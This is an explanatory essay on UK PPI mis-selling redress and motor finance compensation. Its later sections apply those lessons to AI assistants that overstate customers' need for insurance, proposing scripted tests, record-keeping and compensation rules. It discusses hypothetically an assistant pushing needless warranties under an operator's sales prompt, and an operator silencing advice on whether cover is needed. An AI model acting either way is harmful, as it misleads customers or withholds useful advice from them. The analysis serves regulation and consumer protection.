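The FSA could have used section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act to make firms across the industry review their past sales. It considered this more than once, but decided acting through complaints would be faster and more proportionate. Its 2010 rules set out four steps for firms.

1. Decide whether something went wrong with the sale.
2. If the fault was serious, presume that the customer would not otherwise have bought the policy.
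3. Check whether any evidence rebuts that presumption.
4. If none does, work out the compensation.

Most disputes at the first step were about unrecorded conversations. Firms had to accept that a customer's memory could be sufficient evidence, and they could not reject a complaint just because the customer had signed the paperwork, kept no documents or not cancelled the policy. Even a successful claim on the policy did not prove that the customer had needed or understood it. Specific evidence about the sale, including a customer's credible account, normally outweighed general evidence such as training materials and sales scripts.

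Firms objected that this reversed the burden of proof, and pointed to the Financial Services Authority's own research, which had found that customers remembered disclosures poorly. The regulator replied that firms could still test whether an account was detailed and plausible, and did not have to assume that every complaint was justified. The objection has some merit, since a ten-year-old memory of a phone call is weak evidence. But a firm could record its calls and a customer usually couldn't, so it seems fair for the firm to bear more of the risk of a missing record.

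At the second step, the rules gave 12 examples of serious flaws, which overlapped heavily with the FSA's list of common failings. The presumption made a large difference because, without it, customers would have had to prove what they would have done years earlier if the salesperson had behaved properly.

Firms could rebut the presumption without a recording. For example, if a seller never mentioned that a policy excluded existing medical conditions, but the customer had none, the firm could reasonably conclude that the omission made no difference and pay nothing. A firm would find it much harder to show that a customer the seller had pressured into buying would have bought anyway.

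### Customers who never complained

Firms also had to study their complaints for recurring failings, a process known as root cause analysis. They had to look at the reasons for complaints and rejected claims, what staff remembered, call recordings, the bonuses they had offered, and decisions by the regulator and the ombudsman. If a firm found a systematic fault, it had to take that fault into account in each relevant complaint, even if the customer had not mentioned it.

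A firm also had to consider customers who had not complained. The Financial Services Authority gave two examples. If a firm knew that its staff had pressured a significant proportion of buyers, but could not tell which ones, it should normally write to all the customers concerned and offer to review their sales. If some staff had occasionally failed to mention the exclusion for existing illnesses, the firm might not need to write to anyone. It could instead treat complaints on that point as highly plausible, warn its claims department and put a notice on its website.

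The second approach was cheaper but would have missed people. A customer with an excluded illness who had never tried to claim had little reason to look at a notice on a bank's website. The FSA also consulted on a related case, in which a customer reads the small print after falling ill, sees that a claim would fail and never makes one. Consumer groups wanted guidance on this. The FSA decided against a specific rule but expected firms to bear such customers in mind.

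For most sales before January 2005, the regulator had no power to make firms contact customers who had not complained. Two-thirds of all buyers therefore had to rely largely on finding out about the problem themselves.

The FSA thought its complaint rules would cost the industry between £0.8 billion and £1.3 billion over five years, and its wider package between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. Firms had paid over £38 billion in compensation by 2020. The figures are not directly comparable because the estimates covered only the extra cost of the new measures, but the regulator clearly had little idea how much compensation firms would have to pay. It had already tripled its estimate during the consultation.

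### The banks' court challenge

In October 2010 the British Bankers' Association, then the banks' trade body, asked the High Court to strike down the new rules. It also challenged the ombudsman, who was deciding cases on a similar basis. The case was largely about the FSA's general Principles. The banks argued that because customers could not sue for a breach of the Principles, firms should not have to compensate them for one. They also argued that the detailed insurance rules had already settled what sellers had to do, and that the regulator was using complaints to avoid the legal safeguards of a section 404 review.

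Mr Justice Ouseley rejected all of this on 20 April 2011. He held that the Principles underlay the detailed rules and always applied, so a firm could obey every specific rule and still treat a customer unfairly. He also held that the bar on suing over the Principles did not prevent the ombudsman from considering them, because the ombudsman's job was to decide what was fair and reasonable, not only what a court would award. The section 404 power was one way to compensate large numbers of people and did not rule out others.

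Several banks had put complaints on hold during the case, so the challenge delayed compensation even though it failed. In early May, Lloyds withdrew its support for the challenge and set aside £3.2 billion for PPI, as much as the FSA's highest estimate of what its wider package would cost the whole industry. A few days later, the British Bankers' Association announced that it would not appeal.

### An invented refund

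The standard remedy was a refund with interest. Suppose a woman borrows £5,000 over five years at 1% interest a month, and the lender adds a £1,000 single premium without making clear that the cover is optional. She makes every repayment, and two years after the last one, the lender upholds her complaint.

- **The premium and its interest.** The premium adds £22.24 to each of her 60 monthly repayments, or £1,334.67 in total. Of that, £1,000 is the premium and £334.67 is loan interest on it. The lender returns both.
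- **Simple interest.** She also receives 8% a year on each repayment from the day she made it, to compensate her for being without the money. The average repayment was 53.5 months ago, so this comes to £476.03.
- **The total** is £1,810.70.

The courts and the ombudsman also used the 8% interest rate, though firms complained that it was too high. The interest is simple rather than compound, and it accrues until the firm pays, so a firm that delays owes more.

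If the woman had cancelled early and received a £200 rebate, the lender could deduct that from her compensation. If the loan were still running, the lender would normally also have to remove the remaining PPI from it. A firm also had to investigate any claim that the insurer had rejected, because a customer who could reasonably have expected the insurer to pay might be due the value of that claim instead of a refund. It had to cover other losses that were a reasonably foreseeable result of the mis-sale, though the FSA expected these to be rare.

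### Comparative redress

Some customers wanted cover but had bought it in an unnecessarily expensive form. If the only failings concerned the single premium, such as the lender not explaining that it would attract interest, the firm could presume that the customer would otherwise have bought a policy with monthly premiums. It then refunded the difference in cost between the two policies. The FSA called this comparative redress.

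Firms needed a price for the monthly policy that the customer had not bought, and the FSA set it at £9 a month for every £100 of monthly cover. In the invented case, the repayment on the £5,000 loan without PPI is £111.22 a month, so monthly PPI would have cost £10.01. The woman paid £22.24 a month, which is £12.23 too much. Over 60 months the excess comes to £734.07, or about £996 with simple interest. She would receive £815 less than with a full refund, on the reasoning that she had been insured for five years and would have wanted to be.

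The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had first proposed £6, which would have given her about £1,267. It raised the price to £9 because comparative redress at £6 would sometimes have cost firms more than a full refund. Firms would then have cancelled the policies and returned the premiums, leaving some people without cover they wanted to keep. Consumer groups called £9 too high, and the FSA accepted that £6 was closer to what the few sellers of monthly policies charged. It described the £9 figure as a tool for processing large numbers of complaints, not an estimate of the market price.

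If the policy was still running, the customer could keep the cover by making monthly payments at the same rate. The firm had to make clear that the customer might find cheaper cover elsewhere. The offer was most useful to people whose health had worsened since the sale, because a new insurer might turn them down or exclude their illness.

### Undisclosed commission

Until 2014, compensation depended on showing that something had been wrong with the sale. That November, the Supreme Court recognised a large undisclosed commission as a separate ground in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*. Susan Plevin had borrowed £34,000 through a broker in 2006 and paid a single premium of £5,780. The insurer received £1,630 of it, and the broker and the lender kept the other £4,150, or 71.8%, without telling her how much they were taking.

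The court held that this made her relationship with the lender unfair under the Consumer Credit Act, even though no regulatory rule had required the lender to disclose its commission. At some point commission becomes so large that it is unfair not to tell the borrower about it, and the court thought 71.8% was well beyond that point. A borrower who knew that so much of the price was commission might reasonably have wondered whether the policy was worth buying.

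The judges did not say where that point lay. The FCA later told firms to presume unfairness when undisclosed commission exceeded 50% of the premium, and to refund the excess with interest. If the lender in the invented case had kept 70% of the £1,000 premium as undisclosed commission, it would owe the customer 20% of what she paid for the policy. That is £266.93, or about £362 with simple interest, which is one-fifth of the refund she would receive for a mis-sale.

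According to the FCA, customers who had been mis-sold PPI received around £2,000 on average between July 2018 and November 2019, while those whose complaints succeeded only because of hidden commission received around £740. The FCA also made firms write to customers whose mis-selling complaints they had rejected, telling them they could now complain about commission.

### The 2019 deadline

In August 2017 the FCA gave customers two years to make any new PPI complaint. Eighteen firms paid £42.2 million for an advertising campaign about the deadline. The campaign was meant to prompt people who had been putting off a complaint to make one, and the deadline would end banks' uncertainty about how much more they might owe.

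Awareness of the deadline among the people the FCA wanted to reach rose by 18 percentage points, to 71%. Customers submitted 3.7 million complaints in the campaign's first ten months and 8.9 million in its last 14, together more than twice the number in the two years before it. In the final month, firms received 1.4 million complaints and 16.9 million enquiries from people asking whether they had ever had a policy. Some firms received as many enquiries and complaints in the last three days as in the previous four weeks.

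Firms paid £9.1 billion in compensation during those two years, so the campaign cost less than half a penny for each pound they paid out. Many of those customers would have complained anyway, and others may have responded to the deadline more than to the advertising. Even so, the figures suggest that eight years after the court case, PPI compensation had still not reached many people.

Firms accepted enquiries up to the cut-off and turned them into complaints if they found a policy, which added 1.1 million complaints in the following three months. By the end of November 2019, firms had also accepted 3,000 late complaints because of exceptional circumstances such as serious illness. The FCA saw little sign that many people with PPI had wanted to complain but run out of time, though people who never learned that they had a policy would not show up in such evidence.

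### Why the success rate is not a mis-selling rate

The 87% success rate among complainants who had held a policy combines the results of two tests. Of every 100 complaints from these people, firms upheld about 71 for mis-selling. They then upheld 54% of the complaints they assessed for hidden commission, which would be about 16 of the remaining 29.

Complainants were not a random sample of PPI buyers, so neither 87% nor 71% is the share of all policies that firms mis-sold. A borrower who had lost a job and received a year of insurance payments had less reason to complain than one whose claim had failed. Firms also had to uphold some complaints because they had no evidence to rebut the presumption in the complaint rules.

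Suppose a lender sold 1,000 policies, 400 of the buyers complained, and 80% of them succeeded. The lender accepts that it mis-sold 320 policies, but the complaints contain no information about the other 600. The share it mis-sold could be anywhere from 32%, if all 600 of those sales were sound, to 92%, if none were. The lender could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of the 600 files, although old files often would not show what the salesperson had said.

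The ombudsman's early figures came from an even more selective group of complaints, those that a firm had already rejected and the customer had cared enough to pursue. As firms improved their decisions, the share of complaints that the ombudsman upheld fell to 17% by 2019, even though the quality of the original sales had not changed.

### What claims firms took

Customers could complain for free, but many paid a claims management company to do it for them. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public bodies for Parliament, estimated in *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) that these companies had taken between £3.8 billion and £5 billion by November 2015. That was roughly a fifth of the £22 billion or so that firms had paid in PPI compensation by then. On the invented refund of £1,810.70, a 25% fee would be about £453, which is more than the loan interest that the lender returned.

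Claims companies found customers whom banks had not contacted. Banks blamed these companies for the rise in complaints, but the Financial Services Authority replied that claims companies tend to multiply when people already doubt that firms will treat them fairly. That doubt was reasonable, since the ombudsman was overturning almost nine in ten rejections.

Claims companies also generated a lot of speculative work. In the last 14 months before the deadline, firms received 46.7 million enquiries about whether somebody had held PPI. Claims companies sent 92% of them, mostly in bulk spreadsheets. Excluding repeats and others that they had a valid reason not to search, firms found a policy for only 19%. The FCA's campaign led more customers to complain on their own. Claims companies' share of complaints fell from 55% before the campaign to 45% during it.

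### Separating the add-on from the main sale

Compensation came years after the harm, so regulators also tried to change how firms sold add-ons. The Competition Commission's main remedy for PPI was to stop lenders selling it together with credit. Barclays challenged this. In October 2009 the Competition Appeal Tribunal sent the remedy back because it found that the Commission had not properly considered what borrowers would lose if they could no longer arrange a loan and its insurance at the same time.

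The Commission replied in 2010 with the survey in which personal loan customers valued that convenience at £9 a month, against an average premium of £30.50. A delay would therefore benefit them if it increased competition enough to lower the price by about 30%. The Commission had earlier estimated that 40p of every pound of premium was profit above a normal return. Removing all of that profit would save £12.20 on the average premium, leaving the customer £3.20 a month better off after subtracting the £9 for lost convenience. This is a rough check, since the 40p figure covered all types of PPI and competition might not remove all the excess profit.

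The Commission kept the ban. From April 2012, lenders could not sell PPI during the credit sale or for seven days afterwards, though a customer could ask the lender for it after 24 hours. By then, the industry had already agreed with the FSA to stop selling single-premium policies with unsecured loans, and hardly any lenders were still selling PPI. With so few sellers, the ban had not shown whether lenders would have competed on price by the time it ended in 2026.

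Regulators used the same idea for other add-ons. Since September 2015, a UK car dealer selling GAP insurance has had to give the customer set information and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer who asks can buy the day after receiving the information. Australia went further after a public inquiry into bank misconduct. Since October 2021, it has required sellers of most add-on insurance to wait four days, although comprehensive car insurance is exempt.

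In April 2016 the FCA also banned pre-ticked boxes and other ways of selling financial add-ons to people who had not actively chosen them. This barely inconveniences customers, so the tribunal's objection to the PPI ban hardly applies. But it does not address the high prices that people in the FCA's experiment accepted when they saw the insurance late. A waiting period addresses that problem more directly, but it requires a second conversation.

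The National Audit Office concluded in 2016 that the Financial Conduct Authority lacked good evidence that its actions were reducing mis-selling overall. Complaints are a poor measure of current mis-selling because they can arrive long after the sale. The busiest month for PPI complaints during the deadline campaign came about a decade after most lenders had stopped selling the policies. A regulator would have to check recent sales instead, for example by repeating the same mystery shopping exercise every year.

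### Motor finance

For motor finance, its next large compensation exercise, the FCA chose the industry-wide approach that the FSA had rejected for PPI. Car dealers often arrange their customers' loans and receive commission from the lender. Under some agreements, the dealer could earn more commission by raising the interest rate. The FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* lists three features that can make an agreement unfair: this discretionary commission, very high commission, and a tie between the dealer and a lender.

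The FCA set up the motor finance compensation scheme in March 2026. It covers 12.1 million agreements, down from the 14.2 million originally proposed, and the FCA expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion in compensation. Lenders' other costs bring the total to £9.1 billion, according to City AM's *FCA slashes banks’ motor finance payouts as compensation scheme finalised*.

The scheme uses a formula, so lenders do not have to decide what each borrower would have done with better information. Most eligible customers would receive the average of the commission and their estimated loss, plus interest. The FCA bases the loss estimate on its finding that loans with discretionary commission had higher interest rates than loans with flat fees. For agreements since April 2014, it assumes a fair rate would have been 17% lower.

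In an invented case, a customer borrows £10,000 over four years at 10%. Cutting the rate by 17%, to 8.3%, would have saved the customer about £357. If the commission was £500, compensation set at the average of the two amounts would be about £428. This is much quicker to calculate than a PPI refund, but a customer who lost £900 would get the same amount as one with the same loan and commission who lost nothing.

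Lenders have not had to pay anything under the scheme so far. The finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole are challenging it before the Upper Tribunal, as is the consumer group Consumer Voice. According to International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*, Consumer Voice argues that the scheme short-changes borrowers to protect lenders from larger bills. The FCA has questioned the group's motives, alleging that the group and its lawyers both manage claims for profit.

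In July 2026 the tribunal suspended lenders' duty to calculate and pay motor finance compensation. Lenders must still gather data on commission and, where complainants are owed nothing, tell most of them so. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). It could have taken place in December, but the tribunal allowed time for expert evidence and ordered the FCA to disclose more about its calculations, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*. The PPI challenge ended nine months after the FSA published its rules, whereas the motor finance challenge will have taken 11 months by the end of the hearing.

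On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of agreements in the wrong category when it worked out the 17% figure. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement* that the correction should change the figure by less than one percentage point and the average payment by less than £10. Across 12.1 million agreements, a £10 change would total £121 million. A mistake in a formula affects everyone whose payment depends on it, whereas a mistake in a PPI case affected one customer unless the firm repeated it.

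The FCA asked Barclays to pause the full and final settlements it had been offering customers while it resolved the error. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027. If the tribunal strikes it down, a revised scheme could delay compensation until 2028 or later. The FCA may instead tell lenders to answer complaints individually, with the ombudsman reviewing those they reject, much as happened with PPI.

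## How overstated need could be detected and compensated in AI assistants

A customer with a PPI complaint could usually take it to the lender and then to an ombudsman. Someone who buys insurance they don't need on an AI assistant's advice may not have those options, depending on who runs the assistant and what it sells.

### Who is answerable today

The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and is relying on its existing ones, which apply to activities such as advising on insurance or arranging a sale, whatever technology a business uses. Mills (2026) explains in *The Mills Review*, an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance, that a business needs authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, for a specified product, by way of business. The regulatory perimeter is the line between what needs authorisation and what does not.

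Responsibility is clearest when a bank or insurer puts an assistant on its own website. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what it expects of financial firms and technology companies. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they built the system or bought it. They must meet the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need. If the assistant breaks the FCA's rules and a customer loses money, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, according to a summary on Mondaq of the FCA's 2024 policy. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result under ordinary law in 2024. Air Canada had suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the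 tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

Responsibility is harder to trace when the insurer's assistant is an app inside ChatGPT. Mills notes that some financial firms already have such apps, and that customers may not know whether the firm, the model provider or the platform is responsible. Suppose the insurer's app reports that a plan excludes refurbished laptops, and ChatGPT leaves this out of its summary. The insurer is responsible for what its app supplied, but it did not write the summary the customer read and may not have a copy of it.

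A general chatbot that gives unpaid advice on its own is outside the FCA's remit, while a tool built to give financial advice would probably be inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 people, only 40% correctly said that they would have no formal recourse after advice from a general AI tool about investment options. The FCA has asked developers for clear and consistent disclaimers, which may correct this misunderstanding but won't change the quality of the advice.

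General consumer law still applies to these chatbots, though Mills cites the Law Commission's view that the law's effectiveness varies with context and that it may need reform. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a chatbot can also move inside the regulatory perimeter as its developer adds features. Albu lists financial promotions, intermediation and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation, and reports that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. It would be hard to regulate a chatbot as a broker for explaining what gadget insurance is, but one that fills in the application and collects a referral fee looks much more like a broker.

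Many UK retailers do not need FCA authorisation to sell breakdown insurance on goods they supply, and some warranties are service contracts instead of insurance. So the hypothetical £60 warranty could fall outside the FCA's rules even if the shop's own assistant recommended it. The Competition and Markets Authority could act against misleading sales under consumer law, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine businesses directly. But the customer might have no ombudsman to complain to.

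### Whether to widen the perimeter

Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA consider reviewing general chatbots within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The FCA would then clarify its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory boundary, or leave things as they are. The proposed review covers savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, but not insurance, although Mills warns that an AI interface could nudge customers towards a sale or downplay exclusions, two of the main faults in PPI selling.

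The argument for widening the regulatory perimeter is that a chatbot can influence a purchase as much as a regulated adviser does, without having the same duties. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules they must follow prevent them from offering help as personal as a chatbot's. He expects referral fees and paid placement to develop outside the perimeter before oversight catches up.

However, only about 9% of UK adults receive traditional financial advice, and 30% hold life or income protection cover. A chatbot that explains these products for free could help people who would never pay an adviser. If every personal answer counted as regulated advice, developers might withdraw the service from the UK or make it useless.

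The FCA seems unlikely to press for a new law soon. Its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in October that it would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Mills had recommended that it seek new powers in the longer term. Parliament sets the regulatory boundary, so the FCA can clarify and enforce it but cannot change it.

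### From mystery shopping to repeated tests

Investigators could adapt most of the methods that exposed PPI mis-selling.

| PPI evidence | Equivalent for an assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery shopping | Scripted conversations, run many times | The business may soon replace the model |
| Sales files and scripts | Stored conversations, system prompts and model versions | Different companies may hold different parts |
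| Claims ratios | Recommendation rates set against claims ratios | Averages hide which customers needed cover |
| Complaints | Complaints, plus a search for similar conversations | Many users never learn that the advice was poor |

Testing an assistant is much easier than testing a bank's sales staff. In 2005 the FSA's undercover shoppers made only a few visits or calls per firm, whereas one tester using software could hold thousands of conversations with an assistant in a night. The software can also change one fact about the customer and keep every other word the same, which human shoppers can't do reliably.

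But test results go out of date quickly. A bank might use the same sales script for years, whereas a retailer can change its assistant's system prompt in a minute and its model in an afternoon. Testers would have to repeat the tests after each significant change. They should also use ordinary customer accounts on the public website, because a business that recognised a regulator's traffic could show the regulator a better-behaved assistant.

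The largest gap in the PPI evidence is the lack of a record of what the salesperson said. For AI assistants, stored conversations would provide that record. Mills expects firms to need auditable records. A record should also include the system prompt, the model version, the product information the assistant received and the order in which it saw competing offers. A transcript alone could show that an assistant pushed a warranty, but not whether the operator had told it to.

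Recommendation rates are more informative when compared with claims ratios. The £60 warranty pays out £15 on average, a claims ratio of 25%. At most a quarter of buyers can have an expected payout of £60 or more, because a larger group would alone raise the average above £15. For any product, the claims ratio is the highest possible share of buyers whose expected payout covers the price.

Suppose the shop's assistant recommends this warranty to 70% of customers. If their average expected payout is also £15, then at least 45% of all customers are told to buy cover that costs more than their expected payout. Some of them may still need it because they couldn't afford a repair, but a figure that high would be a good reason to investigate. A regulator could calculate it from two numbers that the retailer and insurer already hold.

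The FCA has begun to examine firms' AI more closely. FF News' *FCA Helps Firms to Test AI Safely* (2026) reports that the regulator's AI Live Testing scheme gives firms such as NatWest, Monzo and Homeprotect support from the FCA and a technical partner. That should help careful firms, but participating firms know the regulator is watching, whereas the mystery shoppers who tested PPI sales came unannounced. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of enforcement after the regulator detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies. The report does not suggest that overselling was one of those failings.

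### Five customers and a laptop

A good test needs customers for whom the right answer is known. The five customers below are considering the £60 laptop warranty, which covers one £300 repair. The first has no savings and needs the laptop for work, so a breakdown would cost them £1,200, and the warranty would prevent the whole loss.

| Customer | Chance of repair | Loss without cover | Expected benefit of cover | Right answer |
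|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | 10% | £1,200 | £120 | Buy |
| As above, but with £2,000 saved | 10% | £300 | £30 | Skip |
| No savings, low risk | 1% | £1,200 | £12 | Skip |
| No savings, but the laptop is refurbished and the plan excludes it | 10% | £1,200 | £0 | Skip |
| £2,000 saved, high risk | 40% | £300 | £120 | Buy |

The second, third and fourth customers each differ from the first in one fact, and each change reverses the right answer. The fifth differs from the second only in risk. An assistant will fail three of the customers if it always recommends the warranty and two if it never does.

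Each customer should speak in three tones: worried, neutral and sceptical. The assistant should be tested under four sets of instructions: one that names no employer, one that tells it to serve the customer, an ordinary shop prompt, and the same shop prompt with an added line such as "stress how common repairs are". That makes 60 combinations.

In half the scripts, the customer should state all the relevant facts at the start. In the rest, the customer should reveal the savings or the refurbished laptop only if the assistant asks. Otherwise, the test would miss the most common fault in PPI sales, which was that sellers didn't ask.

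#### How many conversations

Suppose the ordinary shop prompt produces needless recommendations 20% of the time, and testers want to detect a rise to 30%. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a true ten-point rise four times out of five. Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 conversations per group.

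The whole test needs 17,400 conversations, 290 for each of the 60 combinations. At an illustrative 5p each, they would cost £870, excluding the cost of checking the answers.

Comparing the two shop prompts for each combination of customer and tone produces 15 comparisons. If these are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect even when the sales line has none. Testers should either choose one main comparison beforehand or use a stricter standard, which would take about 530 conversations per group.

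They also need many versions of each question, because customers phrase things differently. Asking one version 290 times would give a precise result for that wording only. If ten conversations share each wording, and differences between wordings account for a fifth of the variation, 290 conversations provide only as much information about the overall rate as 104 independent ones. Writing 290 versions and using each once under every set of instructions would be better.

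Scoring needs as much care as sampling, since the sponsored rate in the flight test depended heavily on which model judged the replies. People should read a random sample of replies to check the automated scores. Scorers also need a separate category for replies that give the facts and leave the decision to the customer. Such replies can be excellent, but an assistant that gave no other kind would have no recorded errors, so testers should also publish how often each assistant gives them.

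#### Counting both kinds of mistake

The invented results below show why a single error rate can mislead. Three of the five customers should skip the warranty, and they lose an average of £46 each if they buy it, after allowing for what the cover is worth to them. The other two need the warranty and lose £60 each if they go without it.

| Measure | Ordinary shop prompt | With the sales line |
|---|---|---|
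| Needless recommendations | 20% | 30% |
| Missed needs | 25% | 15% |
| Cost per 100 customers if 50 need cover | £1,210 | £1,140 |
| Cost per 100 customers if 10 need cover | £978 | £1,332 |

The sales line in the prompt makes the assistant more likely to recommend the warranty, both to customers who need it and to those who don't. If half the shop's customers need the warranty, the line leaves customers as a group slightly better off, but if only one in ten needs it, they are much worse off. Customers do equally well with or without the line when about 43% of them need the warranty.

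A regulator therefore needs to know about the real customers to judge how much harm a prompt does, and only the operator's records are likely to show that. But the test can show without those records that the line increases needless recommendations. A retailer could not fairly defend the line by pointing to customers who needed cover anyway, because an assistant that asked about savings could reduce both kinds of mistake.

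### Whether the advice caused the purchase

Proving that an assistant gave bad advice does not prove that the customer bought the warranty because of it. The PPI rules dealt with this through a presumption in the customer's favour. With assistants, investigators can get better evidence, at least while the model still exists, by replaying the customer's conversation 100 times with the sales line and 100 times without it. If the assistant recommends the warranty 90 times with the line and 30 times without, the line very probably changed the advice.

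A separate question is whether the advice changed the purchase, and an experiment on real customers is the best way to answer it. Suppose a retailer leaves the sales line out for a random group of customers, and 15% of them buy the warranty, compared with 25% of the others. If the line put nobody off, ten of every 25 buyers who saw it bought because of it. Retailers often compare two versions of a web page in this way to see which sells more, so a retailer that tuned its prompt for sales may already have results that could be used as evidence against it.

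Nobody can identify the ten, and compensation depends heavily on how the law deals with that. Suppose 100,000 customers used the assistant with the sales line and 25,000 bought the warranty.

- If each buyer had to prove that the line more likely than not caused the purchase, none could do so from these figures alone, because the chance is only 40%. The retailer would pay nothing, although it had caused 10,000 needless or at least unplanned purchases.
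- If the retailer had to refund everybody, as under an unrebutted PPI presumption, it would pay £1.5 million. Most of that would go to people who would have bought anyway.
- If every buyer received 40% of the price, or £24, the total would be £600,000, which matches what the line took in. But the customers it misled would get back less than half their money.

The third approach resembles the formula in the motor finance scheme. It seems reasonable for small sums, when investigating each case would cost more than the refund. For larger purchases, such as income insurance that the buyer could never claim on, a full refund would be fairer, provided the firm has a chance to rebut the presumption. In either case, a firm that has deleted its prompts and transcripts should not benefit from the missing records. Customers who turn out to need the cover should be able to keep it.

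Compensating customers for missed needs is much harder. If an assistant wrongly talks somebody out of cover, the customer could lose £240 over a laptop repair or £100,000 in a flood. A customer who follows good advice and is unlucky suffers the same loss, so a tribunal would have to ignore the outcome and judge the advice on what the assistant knew or should have asked at the time.

### Dividing liability

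Three businesses may have contributed to a bad recommendation: the developer that trained the model, the operator that wrote the prompt and the insurer that designed the cover. Sometimes it is easy to tell which one is at fault. If the operator wrote "stress how common repairs are", it is responsible for the exaggeration. If the insurer left an exclusion out of the product information, the assistant could not have mentioned it.

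Compensation is harder to divide when the caution comes from the model's training. If a model recommends cover needlessly 20% of the time under a neutral prompt and 30% of the time with a sales line added, one could attribute two-thirds of the needless recommendations to the model and one-third to the line. But that is a crude way to divide compensation, because the operator chose the model, could have tested it first and kept the profit from all the sales.

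The customer should not have to work out which company is responsible. For an authorised firm's assistant, the simplest arrangement is for the customer to claim from the firm, which then tries to recover some of the money from its suppliers. The FCA's position already implies this, and the FSA took a similar approach with PPI loan brokers. This gives operators a reason to test models and demand better contracts, but a small retailer may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer.

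With a general chatbot, the developer may be the only operator, so a customer might have to claim against the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, such as a needless insurance premium. The European Commission had also proposed a law to make it easier to prove that someone's fault involving an AI system caused a loss, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

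### Customers who never complain

Many PPI customers did not complain even though average compensation was about £2,000, so very few people will complain about a £60 warranty. A full refund with 8% simple interest for two years would be £69.60, and a claims company charging 25% would earn £17.40. Claims companies brought in millions of PPI complaints, but they would have little commercial reason to pursue refunds this small.

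Buyers are also unlikely to discover the fault. If a laptop never breaks down, its owner may feel lucky or be glad to have had the warranty. Mills adds that people who let an AI agent act within set limits see less of each purchase and may be less likely to notice poor treatment. An agent could add a warranty to an order without its user reading the advice.

Digital records make customers misled by an AI assistant easier to find than mis-sold PPI customers were. A retailer can list everyone who used its assistant while a faulty prompt was active, check which of them bought a warranty, and refund them without waiting for complaints.

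Searching the conversations for subtler faults would be less reliable. Suppose 5% of 100,000 conversations contain bad advice, and an automated checker is right 95% of the time about good and bad advice alike. It would correctly flag 4,750 conversations and wrongly flag another 4,750. The operator could have people read all 9,500, but for a £60 product it might be cheaper to refund every flagged customer. The checker would also miss 250 customers who received bad advice.

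With general chatbots, no single company has all the relevant information. The developer knows who asked about insurance but may not know who bought it, and the insurer knows who bought it but not what the chatbot told them. Matching their records would mean sharing private conversations, some about health or debt, and financial and data protection regulators would have to agree on when that was justified. Less intrusively, the developer could notify everyone who received the faulty advice and tell them how to cancel or claim, as manufacturers do when they recall a product.

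AI may also increase the number of complaints. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises financial firms to prepare for more complaints written with AI, and to make sure they still identify genuine harm among them. Mills thought that customers' agents might one day raise complaints and firms' agents sort them, provided people could take over sensitive cases. An agent that checked its user's old purchases for unsuitable cover would reach people who would never have thought of complaining. It could also produce bulk enquiries like those that claims companies sent to banks.

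### Early action and the risk of silence

Lenders went on selling PPI policies for years while the regulator waited for them to improve, which is a strong argument for intervening early. A faulty prompt is far easier to correct than the habits of thousands of sales staff, but while in use it can affect every customer of a large retailer. Which? told the FCA's review that new AI products could quickly cause harm, and that the regulator should consider whether it had the powers to step in promptly.

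Mills proposes that intervention should depend on evidence, particularly of observed consumer harm, market distortion or firms exploiting gaps in regulation. But customers rarely notice the harm from overstated need, so a regulator that waited for complaints about needless warranties might wait indefinitely. Results from a test like the one above should be enough for a regulator to demand a change to the prompt or the model, even without complaints. Ordering compensation should require more evidence, including records of what real customers bought.

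Early action need not mean strict liability, under which a business would pay for harmful advice even if it had taken every reasonable care. Strict liability could make overstated need worse. Suppose the law made an assistant's operator pay the £240 whenever a customer followed advice to skip the warranty and then needed the repair, and refund the £60 whenever a customer followed advice to buy it and didn't. If everybody claimed, the operator would minimise its costs by recommending the warranty when the risk of needing the repair was above 20%, which is the right threshold for a customer who could afford the repair. But customers are much less likely to notice a wasted premium than a broken laptop. If only one in ten customers with an unused warranty claimed the refund, the average cost of a needless recommendation would fall to £6, and the threshold to £6/£246, or about 2.4%. Liability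 would then encourage the same excessive caution as a rater who penalises omissions too heavily.

The operator might instead tell the assistant not to discuss whether anyone needs insurance. This would protect the operator but harm users who do need cover, such as a self-employed parent with no income protection or a family in an area that floods. Someone with £2,000 in savings would also lose the free advice most likely to show them that they don't need a laptop warranty. The people who lost that advice would never appear in complaint figures either.

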